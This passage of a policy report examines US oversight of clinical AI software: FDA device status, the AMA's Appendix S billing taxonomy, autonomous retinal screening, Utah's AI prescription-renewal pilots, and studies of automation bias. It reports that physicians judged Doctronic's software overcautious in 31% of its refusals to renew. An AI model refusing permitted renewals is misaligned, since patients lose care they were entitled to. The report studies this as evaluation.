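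The FDA has begun to address generative AI separately, publishing a discussion paper in August 2026 that rates a function's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency recognises that informing and directing may lie on a continuum, and that a conversation can become more directive as it gets longer. The agency also asks about tools used by generalists rather than specialists, a distinction that isn't in the four criteria. The paper changes no policy, according to the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, but a senior official has said that the goal is formal guidance (Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). The agency had received hundreds of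 comments by the time the comment period closed in October, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA to keep software that is not legally a device out of any new framework.

### What the status means for a provider

The FDA has assessed an authorised device for a stated use, which the provider can compare with its own intended use. A tool can be a device without that assessment, because the law exempts some devices from review before sale and the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for others. Device status also affects whether Medicare will pay for the software separately.

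No federal regulator has checked whether the recommendations of non-device CDS are accurate. The provider has the maker's disclosures and its own clinicians' judgement, so it can use the information that the FDA recommends for independent review as a list of what to ask a vendor for. A hospital should also ask about each function separately, because when a product combines device and non-device functions, the FDA regulates only the device functions, although it may consider how the others affect them. Clearance of an image-analysis feature is therefore no evidence that the assistant in the same package works. If the maker relied on clinicians having time to read the sources, that safeguard is lost when the hospital uses the tool in the emergency department.

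Most generative tools have not gone through FDA review. By September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any generative device, and a lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication that academic medical centres scrutinise AI tools closely, but that it is often unclear who must make sure a tool's performance doesn't decline. Small practices are unlikely to have the staff for that work.

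Provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Such a rule would apply only to devices, so a maker could stay outside it by keeping its assistant within the four criteria, and its customers would still have to do the checking.

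## The view that the human role depends on what the software produces

The FDA's test for whether software is a device doesn't determine how much a clinician should do with the output. A pharmacist checking an interaction warning has a very different task from a radiologist reading a scan that software has marked, and on one view the kind of output should determine how much human work is required. The fullest attempt to write this view down is Appendix S, the AMA's guide to wording billing codes for software, which assigns the clinician a different role depending on whether the software is assistive, augmentative or autonomous.

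The CPT Editorial Panel, an independent, physician-led body that the AMA convenes, accepted Appendix S in September 2021. Companies and medical societies use it to apply for codes, and Panel members use it to judge the applications. Only one AI code existed in 2021. By June 2026 the Panel had accepted 43 codes classified under the Appendix S taxonomy, in fields that include cardiology, cancer, eye disease and insulin dosing, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

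### The case for grading the human role

A single rule for all clinical software would be too strict for some products and too loose for others. When a program measures the width of an artery on a scan, the doctor can see the artery and the number together, so requiring a formal interpretation of every measurement would take time and probably catch few mistakes. No doctor can approve each change made by a system that adjusts a patient's insulin every few minutes. A rule that required only "clinician review" might let a doctor approve the system once, on the day the patient starts using it, but that approval would not show whether the patient's blood sugar was under control three months later.

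The AMA argues that precise terms help physicians understand how much oversight an algorithm needs and help insurers match their payment policy to the output's role in care. Physicians also needed guidance on when they must interpret and report an output and when it can stand alone.

The AMA's policy is that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, but its code set has a class called "autonomous". Richard Frank, a Panel member who co-chairs its digital medicine committee, offered a way to reconcile the two in AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* (2025), saying that autonomous devices are "still going to be under the judgment of the prudent physician". That is clearly true when the software recommends a treatment and waits for a physician to decide, but it is harder to maintain when the software treats the patient first and a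 physician reviews the results later.

Appendix S is also limited to guiding the wording of billing codes and does not change the state laws on review described earlier. The law firm Shumaker warns in *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* that other laws may still require human oversight of a service that the code set classifies as autonomous.

### The three classes

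Appendix S applies only to outputs that are useful in diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease, so it excludes software such as scheduling tools. Its classes depend on two defined terms. A derived parameter is an output that is a quantity or a category, such as an index, a score or a classification. An output is clinically meaningful if documentation shows that it contributes to patient management, so accuracy alone is not enough.

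Software is assistive when it supplies clinically relevant data without deriving a parameter, interpreting the data or reaching a conclusion. A physician or other qualified health care professional (QHP), such as a nurse practitioner, must interpret the output and report on it. The software should make that person more accurate or more consistent with colleagues, even if the service looks the same as it did without the software.

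Software is augmentative when its output is a parameter that differs in kind from the input. Adding, averaging, measuring and reporting descriptive statistics don't count. An augmentative output also doesn't include an independent interpretation or conclusion. The AMA's example is a program that estimates, from a heart scan, how far a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. The maker should show that the output is equivalent to a measure already in clinical use or, if no such measure exists, that it affects patient management.

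A clinician may have to work with augmentative software while it runs, for instance by adjusting its settings for a particular patient, or may only need to act once the result appears. The AMA expects existing codes to cover most of the work of using the result, such as considering a score during an office visit or using it to plan an operation.

Software is autonomous when it derives parameters automatically and generates clinically meaningful interpretations without a clinician taking part at the time. It must report the parameters as well as the conclusion, so that a doctor has something to check. The word "automatically" describes only how the software gets from input to output. A program that calculates risk scores overnight with nobody present can therefore be augmentative, as long as a clinician still has to interpret each score for the patient.

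The three levels of autonomy described earlier differ in who must act. At Level I, a clinician must implement or reject the software's recommendation. At Level II, a clinician can stop an impending action. At Level III, the software is already treating the patient, and a clinician checks whether the patient is meeting treatment goals and may intervene.

From Level I to Level III, the clinician's work moves from before the action to after it.

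### What the 2026 revision changed

The definitions above come from a revision that the Panel accepted in May 2026 and that takes effect in January 2027, according to AMA's *CPT® Editorial Panel Summary of Panel Actions May 2026* (2026). The revision classifies software by its output and the role of that output in care, whereas the original, reproduced in AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, classified it by the work the machine performed for the physician.

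| | Original text | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive software | Detects data without analysing it | Supplies data without deriving a parameter or reaching a conclusion |
| Augmentative software | Analyses or quantifies data | Derives a clinically meaningful parameter that differs in kind from the input |
| Autonomous software | Interprets data and reaches conclusions | Derives parameters and uses them to generate a diagnosis or intervention |
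| Clinician's report on an augmentative output | Required | Conditional |
| Clinician's part at Level III | Must take the initiative to contest the software's action | Must oversee the software and review its performance, and may intervene |

The original wording was hard to apply because it classed detection as involving no analysis, but nearly all software analyses data. A program that marks a spot on a scan, for example, has to analyse the scan to find it. Under the revision, the amount of computation is irrelevant.

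The revisions in the last two rows change the human role in opposite directions. The original text always required a clinician to interpret and report an augmentative output. Now a doctor may instead use the output within another service, so there may be no separate physician work to pay for. At Level III, the original required nothing of a clinician who was content to let the software continue, but the revision requires that clinician to keep checking the results.

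At least one existing product might change class. AMA's *288 new CPT codes cover digital health, AI and more* describes it as assistive software that detects cardiac dysfunction from heart sounds and an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity). AMA's *Proposed Panel Agenda September 2026 CPT® Editorial Panel Meeting* (2026) includes a request to delete the software's temporary code, 0962T, and create a permanent code for "augmentative" analysis of the same kinds of recording. The stated purpose is unchanged. The revised text supports the new label if the software gives each patient a score or a category and the maker can document the software's contribution to care. If it only flags suspicious recordings, it should stay assistive.

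Applicants on the same agenda use these words differently. Another company asked for an *assistive* code for ECG software that determines the presence and severity of coronary artery disease. A severity grade looks very much like a category, and so like a derived parameter.

Bruce Document Blog's *AI Compares Option D 0429 and Appendix S 2024* (2026), an AI-written comparison of the old text with a late draft, concluded that quantifying something would no longer be enough for calculators and simple measurement tools to qualify as augmentative. The Panel kept that exclusion in the final text.

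### Classifying four products

Appendix S has no flow chart, but its definitions imply an order of questions. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Appendix S from A to Z* (2026) sets one out. The post comes from a blog by Bruce Quinn, a consultant on Medicare policy, and consists mostly of reviews that he had two AI models write. Its order is roughly this:

1. Is the output useful in caring for patients? If not, Appendix S doesn't apply.
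2. Does the software derive a parameter that differs in kind from the input? If not, it is assistive.
3. Does the software also generate its own interpretation, such as a diagnosis or a recommended treatment? If not, it is augmentative.
4. If it does, the software is autonomous, and its level depends on whether a clinician must act first, can stop the action or reviews it afterwards.

*Lesion marking.* A program circles a possible tumour on a chest scan. The circle is useful in diagnosis but gives no score or category, so the program is assistive. The radiologist still does all the interpretation, reading the whole scan, deciding whether the spot matters and writing the report. If the maker added a malignancy score beside each circle, the program would be deriving a parameter and might become augmentative. In May 2026 the Panel rejected an application for a temporary code for a malignancy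 risk score from imaging data. Its public record gives no reasons, so the rejection may be unrelated to the software's class.

A fracture-risk program uses a woman's scan to estimate her chance of breaking a hip in the next ten years. Her bone density would be only a measurement, but a ten-year probability is a different kind of information from an image. Doctors already use fracture-risk calculators, so the maker can try to show that its score is equivalent to theirs. The program doesn't conclude that she has osteoporosis or needs a drug, so it is augmentative. Her doctor has to weigh the score against her history of falls and her other medicines, and would normally bill this as part of the visit. If the program also recommended a particular drug, it would be autonomous at Level I.

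A clinic photographs the eyes of a man with diabetes, and software reports whether he has diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The software is autonomous because it derives a category and presents it as a diagnosis. The revised table, which Shumaker reproduces, places the code for this service, 92229, at Level I. No eye specialist reads the photographs, so there is no physician interpretation to report. The man's doctor still has to judge whether to act on the result, usually by referring him to a specialist.

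*Insulin dosing.* The level of an insulin system depends on how it works with the doctor:

- If it proposes a new nightly dose and waits for approval, it is at Level I.
- If it will change the dose at 9 p.m. unless the doctor cancels the change, it is at Level II.
- If it adjusts a pump throughout the day using readings from a glucose sensor, it is at Level III. The doctor then looks back over weeks of readings and changes the settings or stops the system if the patient isn't meeting the treatment goals.

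At Level III, the patient, or a parent if the patient is a child, is best placed to notice a bad dose at 3 a.m. and most likely to intervene in time, but Appendix S describes a role only for physicians and other QHPs.

### Criticisms of Appendix S

Oddly, this taxonomy of AI doesn't define AI. The AMA explains that the term is neither sufficient nor necessary to describe the clinical use of any single product or service. Quinn gave an example of the trouble this could cause, in which an applicant ignores Appendix S because they believe their service isn't AI. Some Panel members agree, but others think it is AI and refuse to proceed without the taxonomy, and there is no definition to settle the argument.

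One of the AI-written reviews on Discoveries in Health Policy, by Anthropic's Claude, answers most of this objection well. None of the three classes depends on whether the software is AI. A simple statistical formula and a large neural network that produce the same risk score belong in the same class. The missing definition matters only when applicants decide whether to consult Appendix S, which the AMA tells them to do for "AI-enabled" services. The review suggests deleting that phrase.

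The lack of decision rules is a more serious problem because nobody has published evidence that experts apply the definitions consistently. Before the Panel accepted the revision, Quinn proposed in Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) that four experts independently classify 20 or 30 examples, and he expected their agreement to be "distressingly low". AMA managers said at an April webinar that they may someday test sample codes or draw a flow chart, according to Bruce Document Blog's *Can Appendix S Be Made into a Logic Flow Chart?* (2026).

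The same post reports a trial in which ChatGPT classified 12 existing codes using the draft revision. It placed six easily, but the answer to all six was already in the code's wording or the AMA's table of examples. The hardest cases included a liver test in which software measures tissue by magnetic resonance and issues a report that needs no further professional interpretation. The measurements suggested the augmentative class, but the absence of a professional interpretation suggested the autonomous one. ChatGPT also struggled with software that reconstructs a full 12-lead ECG from fewer leads, because a tracing isn't a score, an index or a category. One model's attempt can't show how often Panel members would disagree, but it does identify products that the definitions fit badly.

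One argument for leaving the rules in prose is that a flow chart would commit the Panel to outcomes in cases it hasn't yet considered, whereas prose lets it judge each application individually. That flexibility is less useful to a company, which has to choose a class and collect the evidence for it before it applies.

The line between assistive and augmentative software remains unclear, although clarifying it was one of the revision's main aims. An assistive output may use the phrase "risk for", while a "risk score" is augmentative. The AMA's example of assistive software is an ECG program that gives a "risk-based assessment" of cardiac dysfunction, which many readers would take for a risk score. A company might therefore be able to choose its software's class by how it words the report. This matters because augmentative outputs, unlike assistive ones, need documentation of clinical meaningfulness.

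Appendix S combines two scales, one for the kind of output and one for what the clinician does. They usually agree, but they can differ, as they do for the retinal software. Its output, "refer" or "don't refer", is a category, and categories can be augmentative, but the software counts as autonomous largely because no physician interprets the photographs. It is then partly circular to say that the output should determine the human role, since the human role helped determine the class. In a September 2026 white paper on Discoveries in Health Policy, Quinn proposed replacing the three class names with neutral ones, Class I to Class III, with mutually exclusive rules that the AMA would test before publishing them.

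### The proposed codes for algorithmic analysis

Frank has said that the core function of a CPT code is to describe the physician work a service requires. Software that produces a result without that work therefore fits the code set poorly, and the Panel has received a growing number of applications for such services. In response, the Digital Medicine Coding Committee, which the Panel created in 2024 and Frank co-chairs, proposed a separate category, tentatively called Clinically Meaningful Algorithmic Analyses (CMAA). It would cover algorithms that analyse data such as images, heart signals or laboratory results and produce an output that affects care, even if no physician takes part.

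The Panel discussed the idea in September 2025, hearing an hour of testimony from more than 20 stakeholders, but took no vote, according to the AMA's *CPT® Editorial Panel Summary of Panel Actions September 2025* (2025). The committee held listening sessions and another meeting that December, and the AMA's *CPT® workgroups and committees* describes the framework as still under development. The Panel revised Appendix S first. No CMAA codes existed in August 2026, when a period for written comments closed, according to Digital Health Insights' *New billing codes would let hospitals charge for clinical AI analysis* (2026).

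The delay may suit some of the companies that would use the codes. *A changing paradigm of procedure coding for software-based services*, by lawyers at Hogan Lovells, warns that insurers might refuse to pay for services in an unfamiliar category. Insurers at first widely rejected the temporary Category III codes as experimental, and it took years of lobbying to change their minds. The lawyers still welcome the attempt to create codes for software more quickly.

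The Association for Molecular Pathology objected to a proposed condition that the FDA must have cleared or approved the software. It noted that many algorithms form part of tests that laboratories develop for their own use, over which the FDA has no statutory authority (AMP, 2025). It also asked what would happen if an algorithm already had a code and a laboratory used it on a different patient population. Shumaker wrote in August 2026 that the CMAA framework doesn't address FDA authorisation, so the committee may have dropped the condition.

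Nurses' groups object for a different reason. Hospitals include bedside nursing in the room charge, and the Commission for Nurse Reimbursement found no inpatient nursing charge among 158,475 billable items at one large academic medical centre. Rebecca Love, who founded the commission, argues that if hospitals can bill for algorithms but not for nurses, they will buy more algorithms and hire fewer nurses. She wants the AMA to create similar codes for nursing.

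Love's forecast about hiring is untested, but the nurses have also identified a gap in how Appendix S describes human work. Someone has to respond to an algorithm's alerts, carry out its recommendations and watch the patient, and in a hospital this is often a bedside nurse. Appendix S defines the human part by what a physician or QHP does, so it can class a service as needing no professional interpretation even when a nurse does much of the work that makes the service safe.

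## The view that some software can act without a clinician reviewing each case

The second and third levels of autonomy in Appendix S already cover software that can act before a clinician has looked at the case. Supporters want this to become ordinary practice for some tasks. Clinicians would still decide in advance which patients and drugs the software may handle, take the cases it refers to them, and audit a sample of the rest.

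### The argument from scarcity and safety

The Association of American Medical Colleges projects a shortage of up to 86,000 physicians in the United States by 2036 (Medical Economics, 2026). About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, according to one estimate in the *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which supervises AI trials in the state. Requiring a doctor to approve each output limits how many of these people software can help. A doctor who spends two minutes on each prescription renewal can approve 30 an hour, however fast the software works.

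Supporters also argue that removing the reviewer can make care safer. When a company tests software working alone, the error rate in the test is a fair guide to the error rate in practice. But if the software relies on a reviewer to catch its mistakes, the error rate depends on how skilled, busy and tired that reviewer is, which varies between clinics and is hard to test before sale. This means that regulators shouldn't assume a reviewer's benefit without measuring it, though it doesn't prove that reviewers make care worse.

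Much ordinary care also involves little review. According to the Utah memorandum, doctors covering for colleagues often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent test results. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval. Running out of medicine is also risky. The memorandum cites an estimate that missed medication is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Easier renewals would prevent only some of these deaths, since people also stop taking drugs because of cost or side effects.

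### Retinal screening

The best-established example is software that checks for diabetic retinopathy. People with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many never see an eye specialist. The company IDx built IDx-DR, which let staff in a primary care office photograph a patient's eyes and get a result during the visit.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the main trial in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites in 2017. Office staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures after four hours of training. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded separate, more detailed images of the same eyes without using the software's results.

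Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After adjusting for the extra high-risk patients they had recruited, the researchers estimated sensitivity (the share of patients with more than mild retinopathy whom the software detected) at 87.2% and specificity (the share of other patients it cleared) at 90.7%. Both exceeded the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. IDx funded the trial and its founder, Michael Abràmoff, led it, but the company had fixed the software before the trial began, and the reading centre determined the diagnoses against which the software was judged.

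In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device it had allowed to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Patients who test positive go to an eye specialist, who will discover any false alarm, but those who test negative are told to come back in a year, and nobody checks their result in the meantime. The patients a human reviewer might have helped are therefore the 25 whose disease the software missed in the trial.

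IDx also accepted responsibility for its software's mistakes and carried malpractice insurance. Abràmoff, Tobey and Char (2020) defended this policy in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, arguing that the maker of an autonomous system should be liable for its performance. A family doctor who can't read a retinal photograph can't reasonably be held responsible for a misreading, but still has to act on the result.

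Since that trial, the FDA has authorised competing products, and newer studies have examined how such software performs in practice. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to an AI examination at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the other group. This directly supports the access argument, although the participants were younger than the adults for whom the FDA had authorised IDx-DR.

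Evidence on accuracy is less encouraging. In their *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) ran seven retinal screening algorithms on images from nearly 24,000 American veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. The researchers didn't reveal which company made which algorithm, so we can't tell how IDx-DR would have done. But the wide range shows that one product's success is a poor guide to another's, and that a hospital should test its own product on its own patients.

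Uptake of AI retinal screening for diabetes has been slow, although tens of millions of Americans have the disease. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found that retinal screening was one of only two uses of medical AI with more than 10,000 claims between 2018 and mid-2023. It has had its own billing code since 2021, so the lack of a code can't fully explain the slow uptake.

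### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further by letting software renew prescriptions. Its AI office can suspend state rules for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the field agrees, which is known as a regulatory sandbox. The first company to use this for health care was Doctronic, a New York start-up that runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* contains the terms. Despite its title, all parties signed it in October 2025. The renewal service opened around the start of 2026.

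A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. The list of about 190 drugs includes birth control and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances and injectables.

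The software must refer a patient to a doctor if the case falls outside its guidelines, if the answers conflict, if the pharmacy record shows a newer prescription at a different dose, or if the patient may be having complications from the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal back to one of Doctronic's doctors.

Doctors' review then tapers in three phases. Under the original terms, a Utah-licensed physician had to approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians would review every renewal after the software had issued it. After that, they would review 5–10% of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first phase by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.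 The original drug list has at least nine classes, so if those are the groups, doctors will have to approve more than 2,000 renewals before every class can move to the second phase.

Auditing a sample of cases can estimate how often software goes wrong, but it can't protect each patient. Suppose the software renews 2,000 prescriptions a month and ten of the renewals are dangerous. A 10% sample would include one of the ten on average, and none about a third of the time. The auditors would usually find the problem within a few months, but by then most of the affected patients would have taken the drug. Sampling therefore suits tasks where a single error does little harm, or where another check, such as a pharmacist's, is likely to catch the worst errors.

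#### Results so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports Doctronic's first results, which cover five months of the first phase. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and either the first or a second physician agreed with 97%. When the software declined to renew, physicians agreed 69% of the time and thought it was overcautious the other 31%.

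The 97% agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks. A second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second opinion could only raise the rate. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and relied on information the software had gathered, so they may not have known about a new symptom if the software failed to ask about it. According to State of Utah slides for the medical board, reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. That comparison is fairer, but it could also miss symptoms the software didn't ask about.

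About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found ways a determined user might exploit the system. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot has therefore produced no published evidence about how the software performs without that review, and its first term ran only to October 2026.

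The state also removed two drugs from the list during 2026: flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills.

### Other pilots and the Healthy Technology Act

Utah has since approved Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. In October 2026 the state added August AI, which renews prescriptions for long-term conditions; Expect Fitness, which plans pelvic floor exercises; and Nolla Health, which treats acne. Nolla's software issues first-time prescriptions as well as renewals, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that no state had allowed this before. The table compares three of the agreements, with Legion's figures from TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* and Nolla's targets from Holland & Knight's *Utah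 Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renews about 190 drugs | Renews psychiatric drugs | Assesses acne and prescribes eight creams and gels |
| Clinicians approve before issue | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Clinicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 cases | Next 400 patients |
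| Later review | 5–10% a month | Samples, and audits after incidents | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement with clinicians needed to advance | No figure in the original agreement | Over 98%, then 99% | 95%, and no missed "hard stop" |

A hard stop is a rule that blocks the software from treating certain patients, such as pregnant women. Doctronic's agreement named the rates it would track but set no targets for them. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate on first review would fall short of both newer targets, although the companies may calculate agreement differently.

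Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Texas and Wyoming have regulatory relief programmes similar to Utah's. He and his co-founder have talked to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Federal law lets pharmacies dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), a bill David Schweikert of Arizona introduced that January, would let AI count as such a practitioner if a state authorised it to prescribe and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview* adds that the state's permission must come from a statute, and that an FDA emergency authorisation, which requires less evidence than ordinary approval, would meet the FDA condition.

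The bill was still in a House committee in July 2026. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, which is very unlikely. It would be stricter than Utah in requiring FDA authorisation, though its opponents see it as a path to robot doctors. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought that authorisation.

The FDA's guidance treats software that advises patients directly as a device, but the agency told Politico in January that Utah's pilot was outside its purview. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled no plan to intervene. Utah says it is waiving only its own rules. A company can therefore offer patients a prescribing system without the federal or state government having required a trial like the one IDx ran.

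### Objections and replies

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because doses need adjusting and new side effects appear, and that patients who keep refilling without reassessment can stay on outdated treatment for years. They also complained that they had learned of the pilot only after it had started. A contributor to Drug Topics (2026) noted, for example, that the chatbot, unlike a pharmacist, can't take the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

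The state replied that the software asks the questions a doctor would ask, and that many existing refills are based on no better information. In its own memorandum, it partly conceded the board's point, acknowledging that past records matter most in long-term illness and that emergency doctors and pharmacists can see the patient in person. As a compromise, the office decided that Doctronic should encourage patients to share their health records or take a free video appointment, but that patients may refuse both. The office thought a strict requirement would shut out many of the people the service is meant to reach.

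The memorandum's account of the drug list is also hard to accept. It says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but a few pages later it proposes requiring a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and current laboratory results before each release for patients on certain blood thinners.

On suspension, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that the pilot was safe because a licensed physician reviewed every refill. That is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't answer the board's worry about the later phases, because the pilot is meant to remove that review. Relations have since improved. The board now has an AI working group that meets with the office, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

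Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the board. It objected that busy doctors are pressured to approve what software recommends, so their supervision becomes a rubber stamp. Supporters of autonomy say much the same thing but conclude that the review should be dropped. Public Citizen would instead make review meaningful by requiring records of when clinicians step in, override the software or reject its output. Those records would help settle the argument by showing whether reviewers change anything.

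The group's other complaint, about evidence, is harder to answer. Before launch, Doctronic relied on its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care mostly involves new, short-term problems, so the study provides little evidence about whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another 90 days. IDx, by contrast, tested its software on the kind of patients and in the kind of clinic for which it sought authorisation. Utah has asked for an independent review of Doctronic's data and now requires outside evaluators to vet new proposals.

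Some critics are open to the idea but object to the standard of proof. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He isn't against AI prescribing, but thinks it should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. John Whyte of the AMA also said that AI practising alone must meet very high standards, but he doesn't think it can. The retinal trial suggests that software can meet a demanding standard for one narrow task, but it doesn't show that software can practise medicine.

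### The conditions that supporters accept

Most people who defend autonomous software want limits on it. The retinal and Utah examples share four conditions, though they meet them to different degrees.

IDx-DR and Nolla are each limited to a narrow task. The FDA authorised IDx-DR only for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Nolla can't treat anyone under 18 or prescribe pills. Utah's office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

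Researchers should measure the software's error rate and set the pass mark before they see the results, as IDx's researchers did. Comparing the software with the reading centre's verdict is a stronger test than comparing it with doctors, who may be wrong too.

In Utah's acne and physiotherapy pilots, the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every case. The state can end any of its agreements at any time.

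**Liability for harm.** Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI, according to Becker's. But its terms of service said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Utah's memorandum in May proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The state now bars companies in the sandbox from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and patients can still sue.

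Professional discipline is less clear. Utah's office says that a licensed physician's name is on every renewal, so each order has an accountable practitioner. But in the Doctronic agreement, the state promises not to enforce its unprofessional conduct rules against a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber.

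## Whether clinicians catch the software's mistakes

People who want a clinician to approve every decision assume that clinicians notice bad output. People who would drop the review assume that they often don't. Researchers have tested this on radiologists, endoscopists and hospital doctors, but their studies measure three different things:

- Team accuracy is how often the clinician and the software together get the right answer, compared with how often each does alone.
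- The catch rate is how often the final decision is right when the software was wrong.
- The wrong-override rate is how often the final decision is wrong when the software was right.

If the software is usually right, a clinician who agrees with everything will also usually be right. Better team accuracy is therefore weak evidence that clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

### Planted errors and the early trials

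*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested BI-RADS scores, the standard categories that help decide what happens after a scan. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

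When the software's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct score about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct score 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. The very experienced group had only five members, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

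Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies of AI-assisted diagnosis, points out that real products are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40 and that no patient was affected by a reader's mistakes. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every scan, so we can't tell how well they would have done unaided. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same bad advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert, so a second human opinion can cause the same problem.

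In a study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), explanations did not clearly help clinicians who were using a biased model, although some regulators had hoped they would make faulty models easier to spot. The 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays, and were right 73.0% of the time unaided. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. Adding image-based explanations to the biased model reduced the loss to 9.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations plainly showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

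In the third early trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. Half the doctors had the chatbot GPT-4, and half had only their usual references. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

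The trial didn't measure whether doctors reject good advice, although its result is often taken to show that they do. The doctors may have asked poor questions, whereas the researchers had carefully refined the prompt they used when testing GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 also received a full written summary of each case, so the trial didn't test whether it could have gathered those facts from a patient.

### Newer trials with language models

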